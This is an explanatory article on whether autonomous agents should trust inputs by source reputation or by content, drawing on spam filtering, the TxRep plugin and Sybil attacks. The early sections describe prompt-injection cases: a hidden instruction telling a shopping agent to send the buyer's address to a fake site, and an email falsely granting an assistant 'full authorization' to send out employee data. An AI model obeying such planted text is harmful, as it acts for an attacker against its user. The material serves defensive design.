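# Judging the inputs of autonomous agents by source reputation or by content

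## What does it mean to trust an input by its source or by its content?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It reads outside material, works out what to do next, and takes actions such as clicking a link, sending an email or paying for something. Much of the material comes from strangers. Some of them are wrong, some are lying, and a few write specifically to steer agents. So the agent, or the company that builds it, has to decide how far to believe a page and whether it should influence what the agent does. They can judge the page by who published it and how that publisher has behaved before (reputation), or by what is on the page (content analysis). Email providers have used both methods together against spam for twenty years.

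Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a rice cooker for under £80 that cooks brown rice well. The agent runs a search and opens three pages. The first is a shop's product page. The second is a review site that ranks eight rice cookers and earns a commission on some of them. The third is a cooking forum thread where someone complains that the lid on the shop's model starts leaking steam after six months. The shop wants the sale, the reviewer may want the commission, and the forum poster's motive is unknown. The agent has to decide what to believe before it buys.

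### How a web page gets into the model

A language model only takes in and puts out text, so ordinary software has to open web pages for it. When the model outputs a request for the shop's page, the software fetches the page and adds its text below the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the model's own earlier output. The model then runs again on the longer text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's document on how its models should behave, describes this loop. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the same route for a browser agent, where web content arrives as the result of a "tool call". By the time the agent chooses a rice cooker, its context (all the text the model is working from) holds perhaps two sentences from the user and several thousand words from the shop, the reviewer and the forum.

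Each message carries a label for its role, such as developer, user or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), with tags marking where one role stops and the next begins. Tool output "should inform but not command", in the paper's phrase, and OpenAI's spec gives tool messages its lowest rank, "No Authority". Developers train the model to follow this rule, but nothing in the model's architecture enforces it. OpenAI said in the spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

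In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points to the parameterised query as the proper fix for a similar problem in databases. It sends the command and a visitor's data to the database separately, so nothing the visitor types can run as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

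Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put this into mathematics. A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using an embedding function $E$. The input is a trusted text $s$ followed by an untrusted text $u$, and the same $E$ applies to both. The word "buy" therefore gives exactly the same vector in the user's request and in the forum post. Now take a single vector and try to guess which kind of text it came from. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser still errs with probability

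$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two distributions of vectors differ (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap at all). Requests and web pages share a great many words, so TV is below 1 and the error is above zero.

That argument is conclusive only for the first step. Deeper in the model, each token's vector mixes with those of the tokens before it, including role tags, and the mixed vectors could in principle clearly mark where the token came from. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the two kinds still overlap there. Their argument about training seems stronger. Training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can re-encode the same text in endless ways, so training alone can never guarantee that no version gets through. Their result does not rule out designs that separate the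 two by construction, such as one where a program outside the model decides which actions to permit.

### Two ways a page can do harm

The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Suppose the forum post ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any shopping assistant to send the buyer's name and address to a "warranty registration" site before ordering. The user never sees it, and an agent that complies does something only the attacker asked for. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, a comment deep in a long forum thread with instructions for the agent to drop its task and follow only the steps in the comment.

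The other danger involves no instruction. Suppose the reviewer falsely claims that the maker of the best rice cooker recalled it in March because the pot's coating flakes into the rice, and ranks a different model first, one that earns the reviewer a commission. The agent still tries to find and buy a good rice cooker, as the user wanted, but it buys the wrong one. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) coined the term "attack by content" for false or misleading information planted to change what an agent believes and does.

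Schlichtkrull describes two sellers who each offer airline tickets for £100. One adds that the agent should ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an injection. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. This is a good offer if the seller means it and a swindle if not, but the message would read the same either way.

So even a perfect separation of instructions from data would stop only the white-on-white line, not the invented recall. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still end up in the details of an agent's actions. In a purchase, those details include the product and the seller.

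In practice, the two harms are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack written as a dull office email about restructuring. The email contains a short list of action items, then a statement that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and then a request to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The claim of authorization is a lie meant to make the instruction that follows look routine. OpenAI argues that a filter for such attacks faces the same very hard problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

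### Judging the source and judging the content

A source is whoever is answerable for a piece of input, such as a domain, an account, an author, or the owner of one part of a page. Judging by reputation means using a source's past to predict what it will do next. If a shop has sent 990 of its last 1,000 customers what they ordered, 99% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that it will get the next order right. An estimate of this kind is called a reputation score. The method needs an identity, so that the record attaches to the right party, and a history. A shop that opened last week has too little history for a meaningful score. Where identities are easy to create, one party can pose as many sources at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

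Content analysis examines the text, code and links of the input itself, using fixed rules (such as flagging any white text on a white background), a classifier trained on examples, or another language model. It doesn't need the source's identity or history, so it works even on a page that a stranger put up a minute ago. But the attacker writes the content and can keep rewriting it, and a false sentence may look just like a true one. An agent can search for other evidence of the recall, but it then has to decide how far to believe what it finds, which means judging sources again.

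Authentication and provenance are easy to confuse because both concern an input's origin. Authentication proves that an input comes from the source it names. A website's security certificate does this for a domain, but it is no evidence of honesty, since a swindler can hold a valid certificate for their own shop. Provenance is the record of which source produced each part of an input and how that part reached the agent. An agent that has only authenticated the forum's domain doesn't know that the page's layout comes from the site's owner, the banner from an advertiser, and the complaint about the lid from an account that may be a day old.

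The crudest way to use reputation is to keep a list. A block list excludes the sources on it and admits all others, while an allow list admits only the sources on it. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on SmartScreen, describes the limits of both. SmartScreen, the company's service for blocking known dangerous sites, should block bad sites for agents as it does for people, but new ones appear every second, and the service would be unlikely to recognise a site that attacks agents. Its closest equivalent to an allow list is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or tech scams. But many well-known sites carry strangers' comments and advertisements, so, as with forums, a trusted site can contain untrusted content.

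Any filter, whether it judges by source or by content, can flag a harmless input (a false alarm) or let a harmful one through (a miss). Most filters produce a score and flag whatever lies above some threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags. Even when this rate is low, most warnings can be wrong if harmful inputs are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile pages with a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 pages, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 harmless ones, so about eleven out of every twelve warnings are wrong. Tests of whole agents usually report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack attempts that make the agent do or say what the attacker wanted.

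In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans also have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, some aimed at the source ("who to believe") and some at the content ("what to believe"). The paper reviews other people's research and does not test this claim itself. A reliable informant has to be competent and mean well, and both can vary with the topic. Their example is Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Some claims can be judged on content alone, such as a logical proof, which is believable whoever gives it, or "I am mute" spoken aloud, which is never believable. Most claims are less clear-cut, and people check them against what they already believe.

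The two checks also correct each other, because a surprising claim is evidence about the person who makes it as well as about the world. In another of Sperber and colleagues' examples, a listener thinks Gil looks to be in his early twenties, but Lucy, whom the listener trusts, says he must be in his early thirties. The listener has to give up either their own estimate or some confidence in Lucy.

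### Reading, believing and acting

"Trust" can mean three things for an agent. The agent can read a page, which brings the text into its context. It can believe the page, which here means using a claim from it as a premise in later steps. Or it can let the page affect an action, such as which rice cooker it orders or which shop it gives the card number to.

Reading an input, believing it and acting on it are often separate decisions. An agent that collects scam pages for a fraud investigator has to read them but should believe very little of what they say. An agent may believe a forum poster who says that a foreign shop sells the same rice cooker for £20 less, and still have good reason not to give that shop the user's card details. It can also make sense to act on a claim without believing it. If someone complains that a rice cooker's lid leaks, the agent can switch to an equally good model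 at the same price with no complaints about its lid, because the user loses nothing by switching even if the leak isn't real.

Sperber and colleagues observe that a listener can understand a message without accepting it or complying with it. A language model is less protected in this way, because everything in its context can affect the next token it computes. An attack by content has to make the agent believe a claim before it acts, so the agent at least has a claim to evaluate, whereas a bare injected instruction can make the agent act without convincing it of anything.

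One proposed remedy is a rule that David C relays from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the rule is applied strictly, an agent that has read a stranger's forum post can no longer spend the user's money, since the stranger couldn't either. That is safe, but it also prevents the agent from buying the rice cooker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a less drastic goal, in which a model can use untrusted text for information, but the text can't affect the model's goals, its permissions or the rules for its tools. The agent could then consider the complaint about the lid when choosing a rice cooker, but the complaint couldn't affect where the payment goes. This requires the software around the model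 to track which words came from the forum.

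## How do email providers combine sender reputation with content analysis?

Email providers faced the same problem before autonomous agents did. For each message from a stranger, a mail server has to choose whether to deliver it to the inbox, put it in the spam folder or refuse it. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail did this. Gmail first identified the domain that sent the message and looked up its record. It sent mail from domains with a terrible record straight to the spam folder and mail from domains with a very good one straight to the inbox. A statistical filter then judged the content of the remaining messages.

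### Finding out who sent a message

The sender fills in the "From" line of an email, so a spammer can put a bank's address there. Three standards make that harder by using records that a domain's owner publishes. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner list the servers that may send mail for the domain. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server sign each message so that the receiving server can check the signature against the domain's public key. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the From line, and lets the owner specify what receivers should do with messages that fail.

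In 2006 Gmail relied on SPF and on DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM. Many domains published no records, so Gmail also used a "best guess" rule. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a mailing-list summary of Taylor's paper, says the rule checked whether the sending machine's IP address was a likely match for the domain.

Gmail keeps its reputation records by domain, although using IP addresses would have been simpler. Singaraju and Kang (2007) give two reasons to prefer domains in *RepuScore*, a design for sharing reputations between organisations. Several organisations may share one IP address, so a single spammer among them damages the reputation of the others. An organisation that moves to another provider also loses the record attached to its old IP address, but it keeps its domain name.

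Passing these checks is weak evidence that a message is welcome. Spammers adopted them early, as Singaraju and Kang note, and *Mapping the email universe*, a 2005 conference paper, reported that six times as much spam as legitimate mail passed SPF. According to figures from Taylor, relayed by Metro, Gmail could authenticate about 74% of non-spam and 40% of spam, so a pass raised the odds that a message was legitimate by a factor of roughly 1.85 (0.74/0.40). If 800 of every 1,000 messages were spam, 468 messages would pass, and 320 of those would be spam.

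That leaves 532 messages, nine-tenths of them spam, with no authenticated domain and so no reliable record to look up. Metro found it odd that the paper didn't discuss what Gmail did with them. A reputation system of this kind covers only mail that it can link to an authenticated domain.

### Turning a record into a score

Taylor's score ran from 0, for a domain that sent only spam, to 100, for one that sent none. It combined the verdicts of Gmail's filters on the domain's past messages with the number of times users had marked its mail as spam or as not spam. In the simplest version, the score is the percentage of messages that turned out to be wanted. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 messages, and the filter passes 950 and puts 50 in the spam folder. Users then mark 30 of the 950 as spam and 20 of the 50 as not spam, which leaves 940 wanted messages and a score of 94.

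Metro gives the cut-offs as "say 5%" and "say 80%", which seem to be illustrative round numbers rather than Gmail's actual settings. Gmail classified a message as spam if its domain scored below the first and as legitimate if it scored above the second. The exact numbers probably mattered little, because most domains scored under 5 or over 80. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes the paper's finding that spam domains clustered tightly around zero and good ones spread more loosely between 90 and 100. eBay scored 98.2, high enough for Gmail to let its mail through automatically.

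Many of the messages in between came from legitimate bulk senders with sloppy habits. These messages are hard to judge because Google defined spam as anything the user doesn't want, and people want different newsletters. Metro interprets the paper to mean that a user's own markings overrode the general score for that user, so someone who kept marking a newsletter as not spam would continue to receive it even if most recipients hated it.

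A year later, *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, gave an overview of the whole system. The reputation calculator passed its score to the other components, and a message with a very low score was still classified as spam immediately. The other components included hand-written rules, clustering, and rules that a learning algorithm inferred from examples. The learned rules could draw on a huge number of features, which could include every short run of words or characters in a message, across many languages. The algorithm also set the weight of each feature, so Google's engineers did not have to do so by hand.

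### The feedback loop

A domain's reputation score is based partly on how the content filter classified its past messages, and the score can then override the filter on new ones.

This can correct many of the filter's mistakes. Suppose the filter catches 97% of a spammer's messages. Under the simple version of the score, the domain gets 3, which is below 5, so Gmail also blocks the 3% that the filter would have missed. Now suppose the filter wrongly flags 6% of a shop's receipts. The shop gets 94, and all its receipts arrive. In both cases, the average of many fallible verdicts on a sender is more reliable than a single verdict on a message.

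Combining the two works only while the filter's mistakes are spread across senders. Suppose a charity writes in a language that the filter handles badly, and the filter flags 97% of its mail. The charity's score is then also 3, and it loses even the few messages that the filter would have passed. Taylor and colleagues mention having real trouble with language. In some languages it isn't clear how to compute where one word ends and the next begins.

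Users have to break the loop in a case like this. In the passage that Buchheit quotes from a 2006 paper, Taylor treats their silence as confirmation: "if our users disagreed with us, they would unmark spam". But Taylor and two colleagues wrote in an overview a year later that many users hardly ever opened their spam folder to report mistakes, and that people who downloaded their mail to another program often gave no feedback at all. So the charity could stay at 3 for a long time because nobody checked the spam folder.

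Unreported spam causes the opposite problem. When a new spam campaign starts, perhaps fewer than half of the recipients report it. If Google trained its filter to treat every unreported message as good mail, most copies of the new spam would be mislabelled. Google used rules of thumb to choose which messages to train on, along with methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

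### A worked example

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter whose code, unlike Gmail's, is public. It adds points for suspicious features of a message and subtracts them for reassuring ones. In one example setup, the server blocks messages with 5 points or more as spam. An optional plugin, TxRep, adjusts the score according to the sender's history. Its manual, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Plugin::TxRep*, describes the aim as pushing each score towards the sender's long-term average.

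Suppose a sender has $n$ past messages with a total of $T$ points, and a new message gets $s$ points from the ordinary tests. The plugin computes

$$s_{\text{final}} = s + f\left(\frac{T+s}{n+1} - s\right)$$

The fraction is the sender's new average score, including the latest message. The factor $f$ sets how far the message's score moves towards that average, and the default of 0.5 moves it half way.

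If a sender's 20 past messages total −40, an average of −2, and the next one scores 8, the new average is −32/21, or −1.52. The final score is halfway between 8 and −1.52, or 3.24, so the message reaches the inbox. If an unknown sender sends the same message, $T$ and $n$ are both 0, so the new average is 8 and the server blocks it. If a sender's 20 past messages total 160, an average of 8, and the next one is much more innocent and scores only 3, the new average is 163/21, or 7.76, and the final score is 5.38. The server blocks this message, although it would have let it through from an unknown sender.

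The formula printed in the manual omits the final "− s", so its results differ from those here. For the unknown sender, it gives 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12, which would penalize people for having no history. It also contradicts the manual's own sentence about moving halfway to the mean. The Apache SpamAssassin source code includes the subtraction, so the printed formula is a mistake.

The size of the record matters too, which is easier to see after some rearranging:

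$$s_{\text{final}} = s + f\,\frac{n}{n+1}\left(\frac{T}{n} - s\right)$$

TxRep moves a message's score a quarter of the way to the sender's old average if the sender has one past message, 48% of the way with 20, and almost exactly half with 1,000. According to the manual, the plugin's predecessor ignored the number of past messages. Suppose a sender's past messages average −5 and the next one scores 10. The predecessor would lower the 10 to 2.5 whether there was one past message or a thousand. TxRep lowers it to 6.25 with one past message, which sends it to spam, and to about 2.5 with a thousand, which lets it through.

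These examples use a single identifier, such as an email address, but TxRep keeps separate records for several and takes a weighted average. *The TxRep*, an Apache SpamAssassin wiki page about the plugin, lists the default weights as 51% for the email address combined with the IP address it came from, 21% for the IP address alone, 15% for the email address alone, 10% for the domain, and 3% for the name that the sending computer gives when it connects. A spammer who keeps changing email addresses on one machine therefore still carries some of their record.

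#### How the record changes

The source code adds a message's score to the sender's record before it applies the correction. The sender whose message scored 8 but still reached the inbox therefore has the full 8 on their record, and repeated spam eventually erases their good reputation. If they keep sending messages that score 8, the first six reach the inbox, with final scores that rise from 3.24 to 4.15. By then their total is above zero, and the seventh message gets a final score of 8.15.

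That calculation ignores the plugin's ageing rule, under which each old message loses 2% of its influence whenever a new one arrives. It also assumes that no user reports the sender's messages as spam. By default, when a user trains the filter on a message as spam, the plugin adds 20 points to the sender's total, whatever the message originally scored. Two such reports on different messages cancel the −40 that this sender had built up over 20 messages. A mail administrator can also have the plugin make similar adjustments automatically when the filter classifies a message with very high confidence, but the wiki page warns against turning this on before the filter works well, because it would also reinforce wrong verdicts.

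The jump from 4.15 to 8.15 comes from a patch. Nalis (2021), in *TxRep gives nonsensical scores?*, repeatedly ran the same harmless message through SpamAssassin and found that the TxRep plugin scored it as more spam-like each time. The message count was rising but the total of the scores wasn't, so the sender's average moved towards zero and raised the message's low score. By the fifth copy, the correction was adding 3.1 points.

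While looking into the report, the developer Giovanni Bechis gave another example, in which a sender with 15 messages totalling 20 points sends an obvious piece of spam that scores 40. He calculated a correction of −36.25 and a final score of 3.75, which would let the spam through. He left out the factor of 0.5, which would bring the final score to about 21.9, and the server would still block the message. His underlying complaint is fair, though, since a message scoring 8 from the same sender would end at 4.9 and get through.

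Bechis's fix, which he committed in May 2023, stops a sender's history from lowering a new message's score when the sender's total and the new message are both on the spam side of zero. In the example of repeated spam, six messages get through, compared with 13 under the old formula. However, the fix also makes scores jump when a sender's total crosses zero, so senders with practically identical histories can get different results. If a new message scores 8, a sender with 20 messages totalling −1 has the score reduced to 4.2, and the message arrives. With a total of +1 over 20 messages, the score stays at 8.0 and the message is blocked.

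#### How much power the history should have

In Gmail's 2006 design, a reputation score above the upper cut-off decided the outcome regardless of the message's content, whereas in TxRep the content always counts for at least half. The sender with an average of −2 can get a message through only if its content scores less than about 11.4, so very blatant spam fails even from that sender.

An administrator can also limit the correction. With a limit of 2 points, the score of that sender's message would drop only from 8 to 6, and the server would block it. Rspamd, another open-source filter, limits the correction for accepted DKIM signatures to 2 points by default, according to its *Reputation plugin*.

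The additive design seems safer when a good sender turns bad, for example because someone has hijacked their account. But it has to score the content of every message, whereas Gmail's design could skip the statistical filter for every domain with a very high or very low reputation score.

### Gmail's rules now

In 2006, Gmail used authentication mainly to find a sender's reputation record. Since February 2024, Google has required everyone who sends mail to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate it with SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day needs both, plus DMARC. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain towards the 5,000, and a sender who reaches that level once is permanently a "bulk sender".

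Enforcement was gradual at first. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announces a tougher stage from November 2025, in which messages that break the rules face temporary and permanent rejections. A temporary rejection slows a sender down, and the error code names the problem, such as a failed SPF check. A permanent one blocks the message. Good content is no defence here. A shop with popular newsletters can have them refused because someone set up its DNS records badly. (DNS is the internet's public directory of domain names.)

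According to the same FAQ, bulk senders should keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, that means fewer than 5 complaints on a normal day and never as many as 15. The harm to delivery is gradual, starting above 0.1% and becoming greater at 0.3% or more. A sender whose rate exceeds 0.3% also can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

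These limits look very strict compared with the scores of 2006. Under the simple version of Taylor's score, a domain whose only fault was a 0.3% complaint rate would get 99.7. Most people who dislike a message delete it without reporting it, so Google presumably treats one complaint as a sign of many annoyed recipients.

The complaint rate can also mislead, as Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains. Postmaster Tools, a free service that shows senders how Gmail treats their mail, calculates the rate only from messages that reach the inboxes of active users. Once Gmail starts putting most of a sender's mail in the spam folder, few people see it or complain, and a very high rate can suddenly fall to zero. As with the 2006 problem of silent users, a lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that a sender is good, because a sender whose mail goes almost entirely to spam can also have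 a rate of zero.

The older version of Google's Postmaster Tools rated the reputation of each domain and IP address as bad, low, medium or high. Gmail almost always rejects mail from a "bad" sender or marks it as spam, and it rarely marks mail from a "high" sender as spam. In 2006, eBay's mail was delivered automatically, which suggests that a good reputation is no longer enough by itself. But Google doesn't publish the rule that turns a rating into a decision.

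In September 2025, Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) reported that senders could use only the new version of Postmaster Tools from the end of that month. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* is vaguer about the date, but confirms that the new version leaves out the domain and IP reputation dashboards and that Google will retire them. In August 2026, Google's help page for the dashboards still described the four reputation ratings.

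The new version gives senders something closer to a checklist. A compliance page marks each requirement, such as authentication or the complaint rate, as "compliant" or "needs work". A diagnostic tool adds advice, for instance when a domain sends too little mail or when recipients don't open what it sends. This is more useful than a rating of "low" to a sender who wants to fix a problem. Gmail may still keep reputation scores. Google warns in its guidelines that user reports can lower a domain's reputation over time, and it lists the characteristics of IP addresses and domains, authentication and user feedback among the signals its filters use.

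The guidelines also cover content. Senders should not begin a subject line with "Re:" unless the message is a reply, or use web formatting code to hide text, since hidden text might get a message marked as spam. The second rule would apply to the white-on-white instruction in the rice cooker example if it appeared in an email.

### Cost, speed and coverage

Authentication uses the fewest resources of any layer, since it takes only a few DNS lookups and a signature check. It works on the first message a domain sends, but it only identifies the sender. When Gmail rejects a message at this stage, it leaves fewer for the later layers to check.

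Using a reputation score also takes little computation, because the server only has to look up a number. Building the record takes more work, since a person or program has to judge all the earlier messages. Once a sender has a record, its score can change fast. Taylor and colleagues write that Google's scores changed "very quickly in some circumstances". Reputation can't help the server judge a sender with no record.

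Mox, an open-source mail server, mostly keeps accepting what its user accepted before and rejecting what they rejected. According to a comment in its code, this works well for people the user knows, but spammers get around it by using new IP addresses, domains and signatures.

So a provider has to choose a starting score for strangers, and no choice is good. Singaraju and Kang point out that a high one gives spammers a free run until their record catches up with them, while a low one shuts out honest newcomers. Their own system updates scores at regular intervals. In its simplest form,

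$$R_{\text{new}} = \alpha R_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

where $g$ is the share of good messages in the latest interval and $\alpha$ sets how much the past counts. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a newcomer who starts at 0.5 and behaves perfectly needs 16 intervals to reach 0.9. That makes a good name expensive for a spammer to earn. But the same slowness protects a respected sender who goes bad. Starting from 0.9 and sending nothing but spam, they stay above 0.5 for five intervals. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they fall below 0.5 in the first interval, but then a newcomer can reach 0.9 in three.

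Google advises new senders to start with a few messages to people who are likely to want them, increase the volume slowly, and avoid sudden bursts. An honest business can do this, but a slow start is much less useful to a spammer who expects to lose a domain within days.

Content analysis also covers senders with no record, but it takes the most computing resources. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2007 that even a modest email service might have millions of training messages and almost as many features, too many for a single machine to hold. Some features, such as the text inside an image, take a lot of computation to extract from each message. The filter also has to keep learning, because both the wording and the sending addresses in a phishing campaign against one bank's customers could change every hour.

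Providers also have to rely mostly on content when spammers send from a domain with a good reputation. By 2007, spammers were creating thousands of accounts on free email services, and they paid or tricked people into solving the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Mail from such an account passes SPF and DKIM and comes from a domain that millions of ordinary people also use. Blocking the whole domain would also block those people's mail, so the receiving server has to judge either the individual account, which may have no history, or the message itself.

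## How are reputation systems manipulated?

A spammer with a free webmail account uses a reputation that the provider and its honest customers earned. People can manipulate reputation systems in at least four other ways. They can invent supporters, file false complaints about rivals, replace an identity that has a bad reputation, or behave well until cheating would gain them the most. In an overview of the field, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) focus on fresh starts, careless or dishonest feedback, and phantom feedback from fake accounts. All of these methods work just as well against an agent that picks a rice cooker by its star rating as against a mail server.

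### Fake supporters

A rice cooker with a leaky lid has 40 honest ratings averaging 2.0 stars out of 5. Its seller buys 80 accounts and gives the product five stars from each. The honest ratings add up to 80 stars and the fake ones to 400, so the average is now 480/120, or 4.0. At an assumed 50p per account, this costs the seller £40.

In general, to move $H$ honest ratings with an average of $h$ up to a target of $t$, the seller needs

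$$F = H\,\frac{t-h}{5-t}$$

fake five-star ratings. For a target of 4.5 that comes to 200 accounts, and for 4.8 it is 560, so a near-perfect score costs far more than a good one. The number also grows with the number of honest ratings, which makes obscure products the cheapest to promote. Using the median instead of the average wouldn't help here, because 80 of the 120 ratings are fives.

A common defence is to give new accounts less weight. Say that an account counts in full once it is a year old, and in proportion to its age before that. If the honest raters have all had their accounts for more than a year and the fake accounts are about five weeks old, each fake counts for a tenth, and the weighted average is

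$$\frac{40 \times 2 + 80 \times 0.1 \times 5}{40 + 80 \times 0.1} = \frac{120}{48} = 2.5$$

To get back to 4.0, the seller needs 800 five-week-old accounts, which cost £400. The seller could spend less by buying 80 accounts that are already a year old, if someone sells them for under £5 each, or by buying 80 new ones for £40 and waiting a year. So weighting by age mainly stops sellers who are in a hurry. It also gives an honest customer who joined last month about a tenth of the weight of one who joined a year ago.

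A marketplace could instead accept ratings only from accounts that have bought the product. This gives limited protection, because sellers who buy their own product get the money back, minus the marketplace's fee.

The name "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about networks of computers that store files for one another. If a user keeps copies of a file on three strangers' machines, and one person runs all three, the extra copies give no protection. Douceur asked how a computer could tell that two strangers on a network are different people. The computer can ask a trusted agency, test the strangers itself, or take the word of other strangers.

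The test has to be something that one participant could not do twice at the same time. One option is a puzzle in which participants are given a random value and must find numbers to put before and after it so that a hash function (which scrambles its input into a string of bits) gives an output ending in a certain number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding an answer, while checking an answer takes a single step. However, the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 people. The tester also has to test everyone at once, or an attacker could solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of people with a single machine.

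Requiring existing participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs 20 vouchers, an attacker who already has 20 accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even an attacker with the weakest machine can get fake identities accepted if participants run their tests at different times. In a network of 600 honest participants, the attacker can present one identity to the first 20, another to the next 20, and so on. Each of the 30 identities then has its 20 vouchers, so everyone accepts all of them.

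Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that participants have nearly equal resources and all run their checks at the same moment. The authority can be implicit. For example, one storage system he discusses identified machines partly by their IP addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. He warned that designers should know when they rely on an implicit authority, because a change to IP addresses proposed for privacy reasons would have removed much of that system's protection against Sybil attacks.

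The result concerns only whether fakes are possible, not how many resources an attacker needs to create them or how much the attacker gains. Most practical defences aim to increase the resources needed or reduce the gain.

### False complaints

The same accounts can lower a rival's rating. If a good rice cooker has 40 ratings with an average of 4.5, 30 one-star ratings would pull it down to 3.0. At the assumed price, those ratings cost £15, less than half of what the seller of the leaky one paid to get to 4.0.

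In email, the risk of manipulation grows when providers pool their verdicts on senders. Singaraju and Kang expected attackers to join their shared reputation system under many identities, praise accomplices and mark down legitimate senders. They gave each organisation one vote, however many mail servers it runs, and weighted that vote by the organisation's own reputation. Organisations with a reputation below a set threshold get no vote. Attackers can still gain votes, but they first have to send good mail under each identity, which takes time and effort.

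*Flow-based reputation* (2012) simulated an attacker who creates extra accounts to lower a target's reputation. In its experiments, the system did better when it started with more trusted users. The countermeasures against slander were much the same as those against self-promotion.

Complaints are hard to police partly because honest ones are already scarce. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, note that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it. Users apparently held back for fear of getting a negative comment in return. One eBay buyer told Friedman and Resnick that after a mix-up, the seller sent a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. A marketplace that discounts complaints from unknown accounts, to guard against false ones, also loses some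 of the few honest ones, because a customer with a real complaint may have opened an account just to make it.

### Starting again under a new name

People can escape a bad reputation score by abandoning the name it is attached to. Friedman and Resnick quote press reports from 1998 about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she moved to another. When last heard from, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

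Distrusting newcomers as a defence against manipulation can harm honest ones. In another reported case, a girl who said she was 15 deceived a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting. The group agreed that members should prove to a coordinator that they had premature babies, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to study whether this distrust is avoidable. In each round, players are paired at random. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

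If players can't change their names, the others can punish a cheater in the next round. A player who cheats then gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 points in the next round (−1 instead of 1) if still in the game. So players do at least as well by being honest as long as the chance of staying, $1-\alpha$, is at least a half.

With free name changes, the cheat comes back as a newcomer and escapes the punishment, unless newcomers have a worse time than players with a good record. One way to arrange this is to make newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player cheats them with probability $q$. A player who cheats and returns under a new name will meet an established player with probability $1-\alpha$, and then loses 2 points with probability $q$. They also give up the chance of collecting dues from a real newcomer, worth $\alpha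 q$. The total loss is $q(2-\alpha)$, and it falls only on players who stay in the game, so to outweigh the 1 point gained by cheating,

$$q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

For a very large population in which no one makes mistakes, the paper's formula gives an average payoff of $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of players who leave in each round. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time, and the average payoff is about 95% of what full cooperation would bring.

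Other arrangements in the game can do better in theory. For example, everyone could agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheats, which gives every player a reason to behave, but a single wrong key press would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that with many players and occasional mistakes, no stable set of strategies does noticeably better than making newcomers accept worse treatment at first. The proof covers cases where fewer than 30% of players leave each round. Honest newcomers face this disadvantage because people can change their names.

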